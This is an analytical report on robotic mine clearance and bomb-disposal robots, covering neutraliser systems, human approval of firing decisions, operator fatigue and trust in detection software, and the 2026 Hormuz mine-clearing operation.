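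The British support ship RFA Lyme Bay carried two of a newer system, Defender-Viper, when it sailed from Gibraltar around the start of June 2026 for a possible mission to the Strait of Hormuz. According to the Royal Navy (2026), an operator with a laptop can steer the Defender, a small ROV, or send it to pre-set coordinates. Software helps the Defender hold position while it continuously sends back video and sonar images. Once it is in position, the Viper fixes a charge to the mine. The Defender then backs away, unwinding a firing cable, and the operator calls a warning and fires the charge.

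The Royal Navy considers this system particularly suitable for buoyant mines just below the surface. Such a mine moves with the water, so a charge left beside it might no longer be close enough when it explodes. Ukrainian forces had already used the system, but the Royal Navy gives no figures for how many attempts succeed. Its divers can still do the job themselves if the equipment fails. Stephen N R (2026) reports in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* that US divers there could also attach charges by hand.

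Britain and France are also buying a multi-shot neutralisation system from the Swedish company Saab. It was first fired successfully in realistic conditions in May 2025, according to Barton (2026), in *UK Royal Navy equips RFA Lyme Bay for unmanned MCM*.

The table below adds Barracuda, which the US Navy has under development.

| System | Is it a mine? | Where does the charge go? | Who fires? | Link to a person |
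|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluto Plus | Pilot, by camera | Pilot, using the vehicle's arm | Crew | Live while the pilot is steering |
| SeaFox | Operator, by live video | Operator, who steers the whole vehicle | Operator | Live, by fibre-optic cable |
| US helicopter system | Sensor operator, by live video | Sensor operator, who steers the whole vehicle | Sensor operator | Live from the edge of the search area |
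| Defender-Viper | Operator, by video and sonar | Operator, who positions the vehicle | Operator, by cable | Live for inspection, placing and firing |
| Barracuda | Operator, from the vehicle's images | Mostly the vehicle | Operator gives the final approval | Through a buoy; no live steering planned |

The four systems already in use could make only part of the journey without a person. If the SeaFox's cable broke, for example, the operator would have no picture and no way to fire.

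The table has no column for checking that the area is clear, because the navies' descriptions of these systems do not cover it. The vehicle can do little of this checking because its camera has a range of only a few metres, and an underwater explosion can injure a diver much further away. Someone on the ship has to know where the divers, fishing boats and other underwater vehicles are, and check a chart for cables and wrecks. Massie and colleagues' operator would use the positions of vehicles and probable mines, and an estimate of how uncertain those positions are.

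The last check that the area is clear has to come shortly before the explosion, because a fishing boat moving at 10 knots covers about three kilometres in ten minutes.

One-shot vehicles also make it harder to confirm the result. A Defender survives the explosion and could go back to check, but a SeaFox is destroyed, so the crew has to send another vehicle or a diver, or accept the explosion as evidence that the mine is gone.

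### Barracuda, a neutraliser without a cable

Raytheon, part of the American company RTX, won its first Navy contract for Barracuda in 2018. The vehicle weighs 26 pounds (12 kilograms), is four feet long and carries one charge. The Navy plans to launch it from the same type of uncrewed boat that tows the minehunting sonar.

RTX's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization System* describes a buoy that reports the vehicle's status to the ship by radio and sends navigation data to the vehicle by sound. A distant operator uses data from the vehicle to make the final decision. This is possible because approving a target takes far less communication than steering towards it. A black-and-white picture of 640 by 480 pixels, compressed to a twentieth of its size, contains about 120,000 bits. An acoustic modem sending 1,000 bits per second would take about two minutes to send it. An operator can wait that long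 to judge a picture, but could not steer a vehicle with one picture every two minutes.

Published accounts differ on when the operator makes the decision. *Breaking the Tether* (Taylor, 2019), slides by a senior Navy mine-warfare official, puts it near the end. The boat searches, software evaluates the contacts, the boat launches a neutraliser, and the neutraliser finds the contact again and sends an image "for final operator confirmation". The U.S. Navy's *Mine Countermeasures Unmanned Surface Vehicle (MCM USV)* (2025) also puts the decision after the search. The vehicle finds the object autonomously, and an operator then directs the object's destruction. But in Defense News' *The US Navy just had a major breakthrough with autonomous weapons* (2019), an operator authorises the engagement first, and Barracuda then finds and destroys the mine by itself.

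If the operator approves the target before launch, they decide from the towed sonar's image, and nobody checks that Barracuda has found the same object. On most seabeds a mix-up is unlikely. The worst US clutter class begins at 40 harmless mine-like objects per square nautical mile. At that density, if the objects are scattered at random, the chance that one lies within 20 metres of the mine is only about 1.5%. The chance would be much higher around wrecks and in dumping grounds, where debris collects. Early approval also means that the check for boats and divers is several minutes old when the charge explodes.

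Barracuda is also designed to place the charge largely by itself. Once a mine is confirmed, it moves into position and neutralises the mine, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Mine neutralization system Barracuda showcased by Raytheon at Sea-Air-Space* (2025). A SeaFox operator would steer that vehicle through those last metres.

Barracuda is not yet ready for service. Seapower's *RTX’s Barracuda Mine Destructor in Ocean Testing* reports that a cable connected it to its controlling craft in early tests in Narragansett Bay. Naval Today's *RTX’s Raytheon tests its Barracuda mine neutralizer in open waters* covers its first untethered run there, in 2025. The Navy's development tests were due to start in 2026 and its operational tests in 2027. According to Seapower, an operator confirms the mine "for now". Since the vehicle already has a camera and a sonar and can navigate on its own, removing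 the operator later might take little more than new software and a change in the rules.

### Finding and destroying a mine in one sortie

In conventional minehunting, the search and the return to each contact are separate trips, with post-mission analysis in between. In single-sortie detect-to-engage, one group of vehicles finds, inspects and destroys the mines on one trip.

The US Navy demonstrated a version of single-sortie mine hunting in 2019. An uncrewed boat used sonar to detect and classify a mine-like object, then deployed a second system to destroy it. Stephen Olson, a Navy mine-warfare official, said a small group of people oversaw the whole operation. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer and defence analyst, told Defense News that, by his estimate, single-sortie hunting would cut clearance time by at least a third. The Navy would not release further details of the test.

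Most of the saving should come from cutting out the return trips and the second search for each object. But Taylor's version also removes the pause for a person to review the contact list before the boat launches a neutraliser, so the operator first sees the object after this single-use vehicle has reached it.

That could use up a lot of vehicles. In the earlier example of a sonar search, the software's list of contacts included nine mines and 50 rocks. If the boat launched at every contact, it would need 59 neutralisers to destroy nine mines, unless the crew could recover those that found rocks. An operator who spent a few hours with the sonar images and rejected half the rocks, without rejecting a mine, would save 25 launches. A navy in a hurry might still prefer to use the extra vehicles, if it had enough.

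Some officers want to shorten the sequence further. Captain Robert Baughman, then in charge of mine-warfare development, said in Seapower (2021) that better onboard target recognition would mean "we can neutralize the mine immediately". Defense Daily's *Mine Countermeasure Systems Need To Be Self-Contained, Have Onboard Data Analysis* reports that Navy officers dealing with the Hormuz crisis wanted a single vehicle that could identify a mine without input from headquarters. A person might still give the order to fire, but would be relying on the vehicle's identification of the mine.

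Recent demonstrations have involved people in more steps than their publicity suggests. In November 2026, the shipbuilder HII and the electronics company Thales announced an "end-to-end autonomous" system. According to Seapower's *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), an AUV searched by itself, but operators classified the contacts with the help of target-recognition software. An ROV and an underwater neutraliser then found the objects again for visual identification. The last stage provided "the means to engage and neutralize" the mine, but this wording does not confirm that anything exploded.

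VideoRay's *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), a sponsored article, describes an uncrewed boat that can launch and recover the company's Defender ROV over the horizon. No one has to sit in a boat above the minefield to handle the cable, but people still operate the ROV. Raytheon's HADALUS, a 34-foot underwater vehicle, might eventually detect, find again and engage a mine in one mission. Marine Technology News' *Raytheon’s HADALUS UUV Performs for U.S. Navy* (2026) reports that its underwater launcher has so far been demonstrated successfully.

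One argument for more autonomy is that an operator cannot steer a vehicle in real time when the link is weak or keeps failing. Gibson and Wirstrom (2026) make this argument in *The Strait of Hormuz is Showing us Why Mine Countermeasures Must Evolve*. Both work for VideoRay, which sells such vehicles, but the physical problem is real. They propose that the operator supervise the vehicle (a "human on the loop") instead of controlling it (a "human in the loop"). The operator would still examine the vehicle's report and authorise the next step.

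"On the loop" can also mean that the machine acts unless a person stops it. The difference between a veto and required approval matters most when the link fails, because the operator can then no longer stop the explosion, whereas a vehicle that needed approval would not fire the charge. A veto would therefore give little protection to a navy that adopted autonomy because its links were unreliable.

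### The camera rule

US doctrine requires a camera to confirm that an object is a mine, according to Spendley and Johnston's account of the 2025 Navy briefing. For a mine on the bottom, the towed AN/AQS-20 sonar, which also carries an optical sensor, has to pass directly over it. The U.S. Navy says this sensor records contrast and distance, which software uses to build a three-dimensional image. An operator studies the image after the mission, so if it is unusable, the boat has to make another trip.

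The method failed even in the fairly clear water off Southern California. Spendley and Johnston expect worse results in the Persian Gulf, which is shallow and murky and has strong currents. The officer who gave the briefing concluded that the Navy should identify mines with high-resolution sonar instead, as other navies already do. Their article doesn't give a failure rate or distinguish failures caused by cloudy water from those in which the sensor missed the object.

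Cloudy water hampers a camera by absorbing and scattering the light, which has to travel to the mine and back. For a mine three metres away, about 26% of the light is left after the round trip if the water removes 20% per metre, but only 0.4% if it removes 60% per metre. A stronger lamp also lights up the particles in between, much as headlights light up fog. The vehicle can move closer, but then it sees less of the object at a time and needs a more accurate position to find it.

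Sound passes through cloudy water much more easily than light does. Charlie Rich, a Royal Navy diver who trained on Defender-Viper, said that divers in the dark may be "literally hoping to bump into something", but that the vehicle's sonar lets them see through murky water. With sonar identification, the vehicle could also stay further from the mine, and the boat would not have to pass exactly over it.

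A sonar image shows shape and texture but not colour, paint or lettering. A cone-shaped Manta mine has a distinctive outline, but a cylindrical mine may look much like one of the empty barrels that an enemy can drop as decoys. A clear photograph might show a rusted seam or a filler cap. Sonar views from several directions help. The Thales sonar provided them in the November demonstration, but Thales still followed it with a visual identification.

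Suppose cameras can identify only half of the contacts on the list of nine mines and 50 rocks. The crew then has about 30 left to revisit, hand to divers or blow up without knowing what they are. If sonar instead classified all 59 contacts, and did so correctly for 90% of the mines and 90% of the rocks, the crew would destroy about eight mines and five rocks and leave about one mine in place, believing it was a rock.

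Sonar identification is faster in this example, but it leaves the ninth mine in place, endangering anyone who sails over it. The crew could reduce that risk by destroying every doubtful contact, but this would use more charges. With four destructors per helicopter flight, blowing up all 59 contacts would take 15 flights, compared with three for the nine mines alone.

A sensible rule could depend on the place and the target. Sonar might be enough to confirm a distinctive mine on an open seabed, while a camera or a diver would still be required near a wreck or for anything barrel-shaped. To write such a rule, the US Navy would need to measure how often each method is wrong at close range by testing both on inert mines and decoys in murky water.

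### A robot arm at a suspect device

On land, a disposal robot's operator usually makes all the decisions about the device, as the Wheelbarrow's operator did in the 1970s. The operator drives the robot up to the object, looks at it from several angles, and then grasps it or positions a tool against it. Police or soldiers clear people from the area and report when it is empty, and the operator then fires the tool remotely.

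Driving the robot up to the target is easier than working its arm. Ordinary cameras do not show depth directly, so the operator has to judge from several views whether the gripper is touching a bag or is still five centimetres short. On most robots in use, the operator moves the arm one joint at a time with switches and a joystick. This works for an arm with three or four joints but becomes very hard with the seven joints that let a robot reach around an obstacle.

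Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, tested whether the robot could take over some of this work. Their 12 participants were all experienced. Six had bomb-disposal expertise, including three professional technicians, and six had operated robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest. They controlled a robot with two seven-jointed arms in four ways:

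- They moved a small replica of the arms, which the robot copied, while watching camera pictures.
- They used the replica with an additional three-dimensional view.
- They showed the robot on a screen where its hands should go, then previewed and approved the motion it planned.
- The robot suggested each motion itself, and the operator approved it or took over.

The tasks were to put a cylinder into a container, to hold a box while pulling a cylinder out of it, and to open a cabinet and press a button inside. Across 288 runs, the robot's suggestions led to fewer accidental collisions with the object than any other method, and operators rated their workload lower. With suggestions, the tasks took about as long as with the replica. Operators were slowest when they specified every hand position on the screen, especially those in the bomb-disposal group, but the difference between the two groups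 disappeared with suggestions. The three-dimensional view made operators slower with the replica and did not make them significantly more accurate.

Fewer collisions would be valuable near a bomb, even if the job took just as long. But the robot had learned the tasks beforehand, and the objects were in the same places in every run. An operator dealing with a homemade device in a cluttered car would have neither advantage. The experiment also counted only successful runs, two for each person, task and method, so it doesn't give a success rate.

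In *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019), Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues attempted a whole mission with a two-legged robot. It crossed uneven blocks, squeezed through a gap about half a metre wide, opened a car door and took out a bag that represented a bomb. It then put the bag in a containment vessel, pushed in the tray and pressed the button to close the vessel. The operator sat behind a curtain, placed waypoints, matched stored models of objects to the robot's sensor data, and approved many of the movements after seeing a preview.

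The robot completed 19 of 33 timed runs, or 58%. The successful runs averaged 37 minutes 42 seconds, within the one-hour limit. Pushing in the tray was the longest step, at more than six minutes on average, and retrieving the bag took almost five. All 14 failures came from falls or from walking positions the robot could not get out of, and faulty force readings caused six of the ten falls. The team changed the hardware and software between runs, so 58% is not a settled success rate. A tracked robot would not have fallen, but one strong enough to open the door would probably have been too wide for the gap.

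In the fastest complete run, the robot stood still for 13 of the 27 minutes while the operator adjusted a view, changed a mode or confirmed a plan, or while the software produced one. Halving those pauses would cut the run to about 20 minutes. Human approval slowed the run because the operator had to give it so many times.

Better controls can also save time without giving the robot more decisions. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares four ways of operating two robot arms from a distance. Handing over a cup took 60 seconds with the researchers' own system and 77 to 98 seconds with the three alternatives. Folding a towel took 157 seconds, compared with 179 to 234. The researchers' system succeeded in all 40 cup trials and 39 of 40 towel trials. A failed grasp in these household tasks wastes a few seconds, but one failure in 40 would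 be a poor record for moving a live bomb.

### Testing the case for a human decision

The most obvious reason to have a person approve every explosion is that an explosion can't be undone. However, this approval doesn't prevent missed mines if software alone decides which contacts to dismiss. On an open seabed, dismissing a mine as a rock is the more serious error because it leaves the mine in place, whereas blowing up a rock wastes only a charge and some time.

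Rare and disguised targets are a stronger reason for a person to confirm the target. Software may have been trained on few or no examples of a new mine or a homemade bomb. A person can notice that a barrel has an odd fitting, ask a colleague or decide to wait. In Massie and colleagues' plan, an operator who can't classify a mine reports this and asks for orders. Software can also report uncertainty, but someone has to receive the report. People make mistakes too, perhaps more often after looking at 50 rocks in a row. Most experiments comparing people with software used survey sonar images, and the results may not apply to a camera picture taken two metres from the target.

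The strongest reason to leave the firing decision to a person is that the vehicle may not detect everyone and everything nearby. Even perfect mine recognition would not reveal that a diver had entered the water or that a cable ran under the sand. Charts, radar, lookouts and radio calls provide that information, and most of it reaches the ship rather than the vehicle. A computer on the ship could combine some of it, but would miss a swimmer or a small wooden boat that nobody had reported. On land, the people at the cordon may be the only ones who know that someone has refused to leave a building.

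Navies already accept that influence sweeping sets off mines without anyone ordering each explosion. A sweep carries no explosive, so nothing blows up if there is no mine, but a neutraliser carries a charge and can destroy a cable or a wreck as easily as a mine. The precedent therefore supports firing a neutraliser automatically only where the navy has good reason to believe there is nothing else to damage. Whether a neutraliser that fires automatically would legally be an autonomous weapon is a separate question.

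However, leaving these decisions to an operator takes time. If the operator needs five minutes to judge each of the 59 contacts and each inspection takes half an hour, the decisions add about five hours to roughly 30 hours of inspection. Removing them would shorten the job by 14%, much less than the third that Clark expected from single-sortie hunting. Most of the gain from single-sortie hunting is therefore possible with the operator still deciding whether to fire. Five hours may still be too long for a crew under missile attack, and the delay grows if several vehicles are waiting for the same operator.

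Unreliable links are harder to work around, but a bottom or moored mine will normally still be there an hour later. A vehicle that gets no answer can therefore mark the place, as Massie and colleagues suggest for mines that it cannot destroy, and move on to the next contact or surface to restore communications. This uses battery power and may require another trip. A drifting mine, however, may have moved out of the camera's view and closer to a ship by the time an operator answers.

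## Supervising several robots: workload, attention and trust

A pilot steering one ROV is busy watching and controlling it for the whole dive. An operator supervising several vehicles checks each one occasionally, reviews images that software has already searched, and responds to alerts. Each vehicle takes less work, but the operator may go an hour without seeing a mine and then have to handle two contacts and a failing battery at once.

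### Long watches and rare mines

People's attention tends to fall during a long watch for rare events, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Minehunting crews had this problem before they had robots. *Scoping Study on DRDC Toronto Future Research Regarding Naval Mine Countermeasures* (Pavlovic, Ho and colleagues, 2012) describes what eight Canadian observers saw aboard three NATO minehunters and a command ship during an exercise in 2011. Sonar operators kept watches of up to six hours, alternating an hour at the screen with an hour off. Yet earlier research suggests that people looking for a few scattered targets can search steadily for only about 30 minutes.

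The observers did not count missed contacts, so nobody knows how the long watches affected detection. They noted that little evidence supported the hour-on, hour-off routine. Watch schedules should be easier to improve in post-mission analysis, because an operator can pause a recording and take a break, which is impossible with live sonar.

The best recent experiment tested tired operators. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analyses results from 36 US military personnel formally trained in this kind of search. The participants scrolled through sonar recordings from practice missions, to which the researchers had added images of targets. Each recording contained five targets of the type participants were mainly looking for and five of other types.

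The participants did this four times in about 24 hours without sleep or caffeine: at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets. In the other, which was always one of the first two, they searched without help.

When rested, participants found 79.4% of the main targets with the software and 78.7% without it. The software did not reduce their false alarms either. By the last session, their average alertness score, estimated from a wristband, had fallen from above 80 to 58 out of 100, where a score below 70 indicates impairment. They still found 78.3% of the targets, and they finished in 73 minutes instead of 103.

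The software may not be the reason for this, since nobody searched without it when tired. An earlier experiment by the same group found that unaided operators also kept up their performance through a night without sleep. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice are the more likely explanation.

The result does not show that long watches are harmless either, because the researchers compared whole sessions, not the first half-hour of a session with the last. Every recording also contained ten targets, whereas a real operator may search an entire recording that has none. Other research on visual search has found that people give up sooner when targets are rare.

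### Accepting and rejecting the software's answers

Automation complacency means accepting a machine's answer without checking it properly. In the same experiment, operators accepted about 27% of the software's false cues when they were rested and 21% to 23% when they were tired, so fatigue did not make them more complacent.

They made the opposite mistake nearly as often. Rested operators rejected 22% of the correct cues, and tired ones rejected 17% to 19%. The software had circled a high proportion of the main targets, so most of the targets the operators missed were probably already circled on their screens.

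In the earlier example of a contact list with nine mines and 50 rocks, a review at the rested operators' rates would leave about seven mines and 13 rocks. It would save about 19 hours of inspection but remove two mines that the software had found. The experiment used different images and a different mix of objects, so results on a real list could be better or worse, but a human check can remove mines as well as rocks.

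Fatigue did affect how well the operators judged their own answers. They rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. The average rating for real targets stayed at about 3.6, but the average for false alarms rose from 2.1 when the operators were rested to 2.5 in the last session. Navies use such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a contact, so if a tired operator is too confident about a rock, a navy could send a vehicle to it before a mine.

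Trust in the software fell over the same period, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, although the software behaved the same way throughout. The operators kept accepting its cues at about the same rate, so a navy would learn little about how operators used the software by asking only how much they trusted it. The drop in trust may have come from repeated use rather than tiredness, because the two increased together.

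### One operator, several vehicles

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator supervising several AUVs might see that one vehicle's battery is low, realise that the vehicle cannot finish its route, and work out which part of the seabed will be left unsearched.

The MIT study by Massie and colleagues describes how one operator would direct several vehicles. The operator's main task is reviewing images, which includes checking whether new ones have arrived and are good enough to use, whether the vehicles are on course and on time, and whether any area still has to be searched. The operator interrupts this work to neutralise a mine, monitor a target, reallocate a vehicle or replan a route.

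Alerts about a faulty vehicle or a possible target can interrupt any of these. The operator may postpone an alert, for example to finish dealing with a mine. The display then has to show that the alert is still unanswered, when it first sounded and what could go wrong in the meantime.

Suppose the alert concerns an AUV that has fallen behind schedule. The operator first checks whether the vehicle is working properly, then looks for a shorter route that avoids forbidden areas. If there isn't one, the operator may need another vehicle. The computer lists suitable vehicles nearby, and the operator picks those that can stay longest in the area and whose current tasks are no more important than the delayed one. The operator then has to wait for a communication link to send the new route, and confirm that the vehicle received it. By the time the operator returns to the images, they may have forgotten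 where they stopped.

Massie and colleagues therefore treat the return to work as a separate step, called "What is the next task?", which the display should support. They sort 135 pieces of information that an operator may need during a mission into 15 groups, seven of which must always be available.

In one of their hypothetical examples, one person supervises six vehicles in the air and water, but their term "operator" can also mean a team. Their lists are more useful for designing a display than for deciding how many people to assign to it.

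In the 2011 exercise, the task force commander overloaded crews with information by broadcasting every message to every ship, whether or not it concerned that ship. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, the minehunters' crews missed important instructions, and reading the messages distracted them from the mission. An alert system that reports every minor fault on six vehicles could have the same effect on one operator.

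### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

The usual starting point is a calculation called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. The number of robots that one person can handle is:

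fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If an AUV can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or five vehicles. Each vehicle takes up five minutes of every 25, a fifth of the operator's time, so five vehicles take up all of it.

This works only if no two vehicles need the operator at the same time. If all five need attention at once, the last one waits 20 minutes. The operator also needs time to recall what a vehicle was doing before making a decision about it. If that takes two minutes, each interaction lasts seven minutes and the formula gives 3.9, or three whole vehicles.

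The table below combines both problems. It assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions, and that the operator handles one vehicle at a time.

| Vehicles | Working alone on average, with 5-minute interactions | Average wait for the operator | Working alone on average, with 7-minute interactions | Average wait for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
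| 3 | 2.2 | 2 minutes | 1.9 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4 minutes | 2.3 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6 minutes | 2.6 | 12 minutes |

With perfect timing and five-minute interactions, four of the five vehicles would be working alone at any moment, but with random timing and seven-minute interactions, only 2.6 are on average. In the second case, adding the fifth vehicle increases the average number working by about a quarter of a vehicle and makes all five wait longer.

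Experiments with simulated aircraft gave similar results. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that accounting for the time aircraft wait for the operator cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing situation awareness. Even when a highly automated system needed the operator only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. A fan-out of five would drop to fewer than two vehicles with the 67% reduction and to just over three with the 36% reduction.

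In another experiment, described in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busy operators also keep vehicles waiting longer. Their simulation predicted the results for other teams of vehicles more accurately when it included this effect. A planner who fills every minute of an operator's time should therefore expect longer delays.

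None of these figures comes from mine hunting, where delays may do less harm. An aircraft burns fuel while it circles, but an AUV can wait on the surface or the seabed, and most mines stay where they are. A navy might therefore accept a longer queue of AUVs than of aircraft. However, an alert from a crewless boat drifting towards a shipping lane should go to the front of the queue.

The formula can also mislead because, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, slowing a robot down raises its neglect time without getting more done. They also expect interaction time to rise as robots are added, because the operator has more to remember. They suggest measuring fan-out directly by giving operators more robots than they can manage and counting how many are working effectively on average. A navy could do this in an exercise, with vehicles searching a practice minefield.

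The fan-out for survey AUVs is much lower if the calculation includes the time needed to review their images. An AUV that dives for eight hours after ten minutes of preparation has a fan-out of 49. If each dive also produces sonar data that takes three hours to review, one person working without a break could keep up with only two AUVs diving around the clock.

### Why a land robot may need two people

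A teleoperated robot has almost no neglect time because it stops, or goes wrong, when the operator looks away, so its fan-out is about one. Teams on land often use two or more people for a single robot, because someone also has to work out what the camera is showing, watch the surroundings, talk to the commander and perhaps manage a cable. The formula counts only the attention the robot needs, and it can never give less than one robot per person.

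The clearest field evidence comes from search and rescue rather than bomb disposal. Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues watched operators use small teleoperated robots during a 16-hour disaster drill in Miami. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They had trouble relating the camera's view to their understanding of the site and compensated by talking to teammates who could see more, so a second person helped them understand the situation as well as share the work.

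A bomb-disposal operator has the same narrow view and also has to control an arm. Even when the robot suggests movements, as in the system Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues tested, the operator has to approve or correct each one. If a robot works for 30 seconds between approvals and each approval takes ten seconds, one person could in theory run four such robots. If recalling what is happening at each robot takes another 30 seconds, the fan-out drops to 1.75, so one person could run only one.

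Automation frees an operator for other work only when the gaps between interactions are long enough to use. A breaching vehicle that drives itself for ten minutes between waypoints might provide such a gap, but a robot arm working on a suspect car seldom does, even with advanced software. An army that wants fewer people per robot would therefore do better to automate driving first.

### Telling operators how the software performs

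One remedy for misplaced trust is to tell operators how often the software is wrong. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people from a Canadian university, who looked for mines in sonar images using two settings of the same ATR software. One setting raised a false alarm in 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. The other raised false alarms in 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half of the participants which setting they had.

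Participants who knew the setting trusted the software more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same. Those who did not know it reported mines more readily when the software raised more false alarms, although the number of mines had not changed. Knowing the setting did not significantly improve the ability to tell mines from other objects.

Participants using the software were no more accurate than participants or the software alone. Participants were right 84% of the time without the software, once they had some practice, and 81% or 82% of the time with it. The software alone was right 83% of the time.

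The participants were novices, and half of the images contained a mine. At the lower false-alarm setting, 87% of the software's cues were correct, but only 6% would be correct in the earlier example of 10 mines among 1,000 rocks. Someone who had learned to trust the software in the laboratory would be badly misled at sea. Knocton and colleagues suggest studying whether operators do better if they know what share of the cues is correct. Knowing this would at least prepare them for a list made up mostly of rocks.

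Software could also show its confidence in each cue. Smith and colleagues recommend trying this but did not test it. The confidence figures would need checking on the seabed being searched. If the software marked a hundred contacts as 80% certain to be mines and only 20 were, the display would encourage the complacency it was meant to prevent.

Explanations have a weaker record. The heat maps in the earlier sonar tests slowed operators down without improving their decisions. A Belgian seminar, *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users* (2024), nevertheless presented similar maps, along with estimates of uncertainty, as a way to win operators' trust. Such maps may well help developers find faults in the software. But more trust helps operators only if the software is reliable, and trust rose among Knocton's participants without any change in detection.

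Research on this continues, but it has so far produced more plans than results. Aren Hunter, one of Knocton's co-authors, argued in Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (February 2026) that underwater software has to learn from Canadian operators if they are to trust it. In Belgium, Gugliotta and Lo Bue interviewed experienced sonar operators and instructors for *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Mine-Hunter's Sonar Operators* (2025). They want to use the findings to design training that keeps operators engaged when AI takes over part of the search. Their work is part of a larger Royal Military Academy project, *Training trust in automation*, which runs until June 2029.

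### Test targets, second readers and practice by hand

Inserting images of mines into real recordings would give operators something to find and show how many they miss. Airport security does the same by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Smith's and Knocton's teams both inserted targets convincingly enough for their experiments, so the technique is available. People search longer when targets appear more often, but this is only indirect evidence that the technique would keep sonar operators alert.

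Measuring one person's performance would take many test targets. An operator who finds 16 out of 20 might have a true detection rate between 56% and 94%. After ten such sessions, with 160 found out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. The software must also remove the test targets from the final contact list, or a crew could spend half an hour looking for a mine that exists only in an image.

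A second operator could recover some of the mines that the first one rejects. In the example based on Smith's results, the first operator removed about two mines and 37 rocks from the list. If a second operator looked at those 39 images and made the same kinds of mistakes independently, they would put back one or two mines and about ten rocks. That would add about six hours of inspection, much less than the 19 hours the first review saved.

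The two operators may not judge the images independently, however. A second operator who knows that a colleague has already rejected an image will probably look at it less carefully. The team could hide the first answer and mix the rejected images with others. This wouldn't help with a mine that looks like a rock to everybody, and the second review would double the number of people involved.

Operators who mostly check cues may also lose the ability to search without them. There is little direct evidence on how fast this happens in mine hunting. Knocton's novices improved from 70% to 84% correct between their first and second unaided rounds, but this does not show how quickly experts lose the skill. The loss would matter most when the seabed or type of mine is new to the software, because operators would then have to rely on their own searching.

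Regular practice at searching without the software might do little harm to a navy's results. Smith's rested operators took 89 minutes to search a recording without the software and 103 minutes with it, and found the same share of targets both ways. If its operators and software were as good as those, a navy could have people search some of its recordings unaided without finding fewer mines. These people might also find mines that the software had missed.

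## Who is still exposed to danger

An operator who overlooks a mine on a screen is usually far away if it explodes. The mine endangers whoever is closest to it, so a robot that takes over one step protects only the people who used to do that step.

| People at risk | What a robot can do for them | What still endangers them |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | Carry the sonar or detector through the mined area | Staying within radio range of a boat; searching again on foot behind a machine |
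| People who place the charge | Carry the charge to the mine | Going themselves when the robot fails or is not there |
| Launch and recovery crews | Very little | Missiles, shellfire, rough seas, and fetching a robot that has broken down |
| People who use the water or land afterwards | Make the first pass with nobody aboard | Every mine that the search missed |

### Four months in the Strait of Hormuz

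The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and said it had laid mines there. In April, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced that underwater drones would help open a new passage.

On 6 September, the Financial Times described a US mine-clearing operation in Hormuz, citing people familiar with it. The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz* and Stephen N R summarise its report. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspicious object, a small team of Navy divers or SEALs, the Navy's special forces, could go out in an inflatable boat, and a diver could swim to the object and attach a charge for the team to detonate. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines.

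The work took four months, mostly at night, while US and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes. Neither summary gives the number of mines that divers destroyed or the number that robots destroyed.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, and the Financial Times' sources agree that divers took part in the mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) quotes Cooper's video announcement in August, which credited "Navy divers, Navy SEALs, and U.S. air power". Cooper did not explain what the aircraft did. The aircraft may have carried mine-clearing equipment, watched for minelayers or attacked missile sites. He also did not mention robots in that sentence, but this is weak evidence that they did little, because it was a short tribute to the troops and Central Command had announced the use of robots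 in April.

No US casualties were reported, which is a good result for work under fire but does not show that the diving was safe. The number of dives to suspected mines is not public. If there were 80, and each carried a nearly 4% risk of death or injury, there would still have been a one-in-20 chance that nobody was hurt.

The number of dives depends heavily on how well the robots distinguish mines from rocks. In the earlier example of a contact list with nine mines and 50 rocks, divers who had to inspect everything would make 59 dives. If a robot with a camera correctly identified every contact first, they would make nine. Checking a false alarm takes a robot half an hour, but if a diver has to check it, the diver must enter the water and the boat's crew must go out under threat from the missiles.

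### Why divers still went in

Bill Hamblet, a retired US Navy captain, told the Financial Times that the discovery of a mine is "usually followed up by a navy diver" who places the charge. His remark does not explain why commanders chose a diver for any particular mine when they also had robots that could destroy one.

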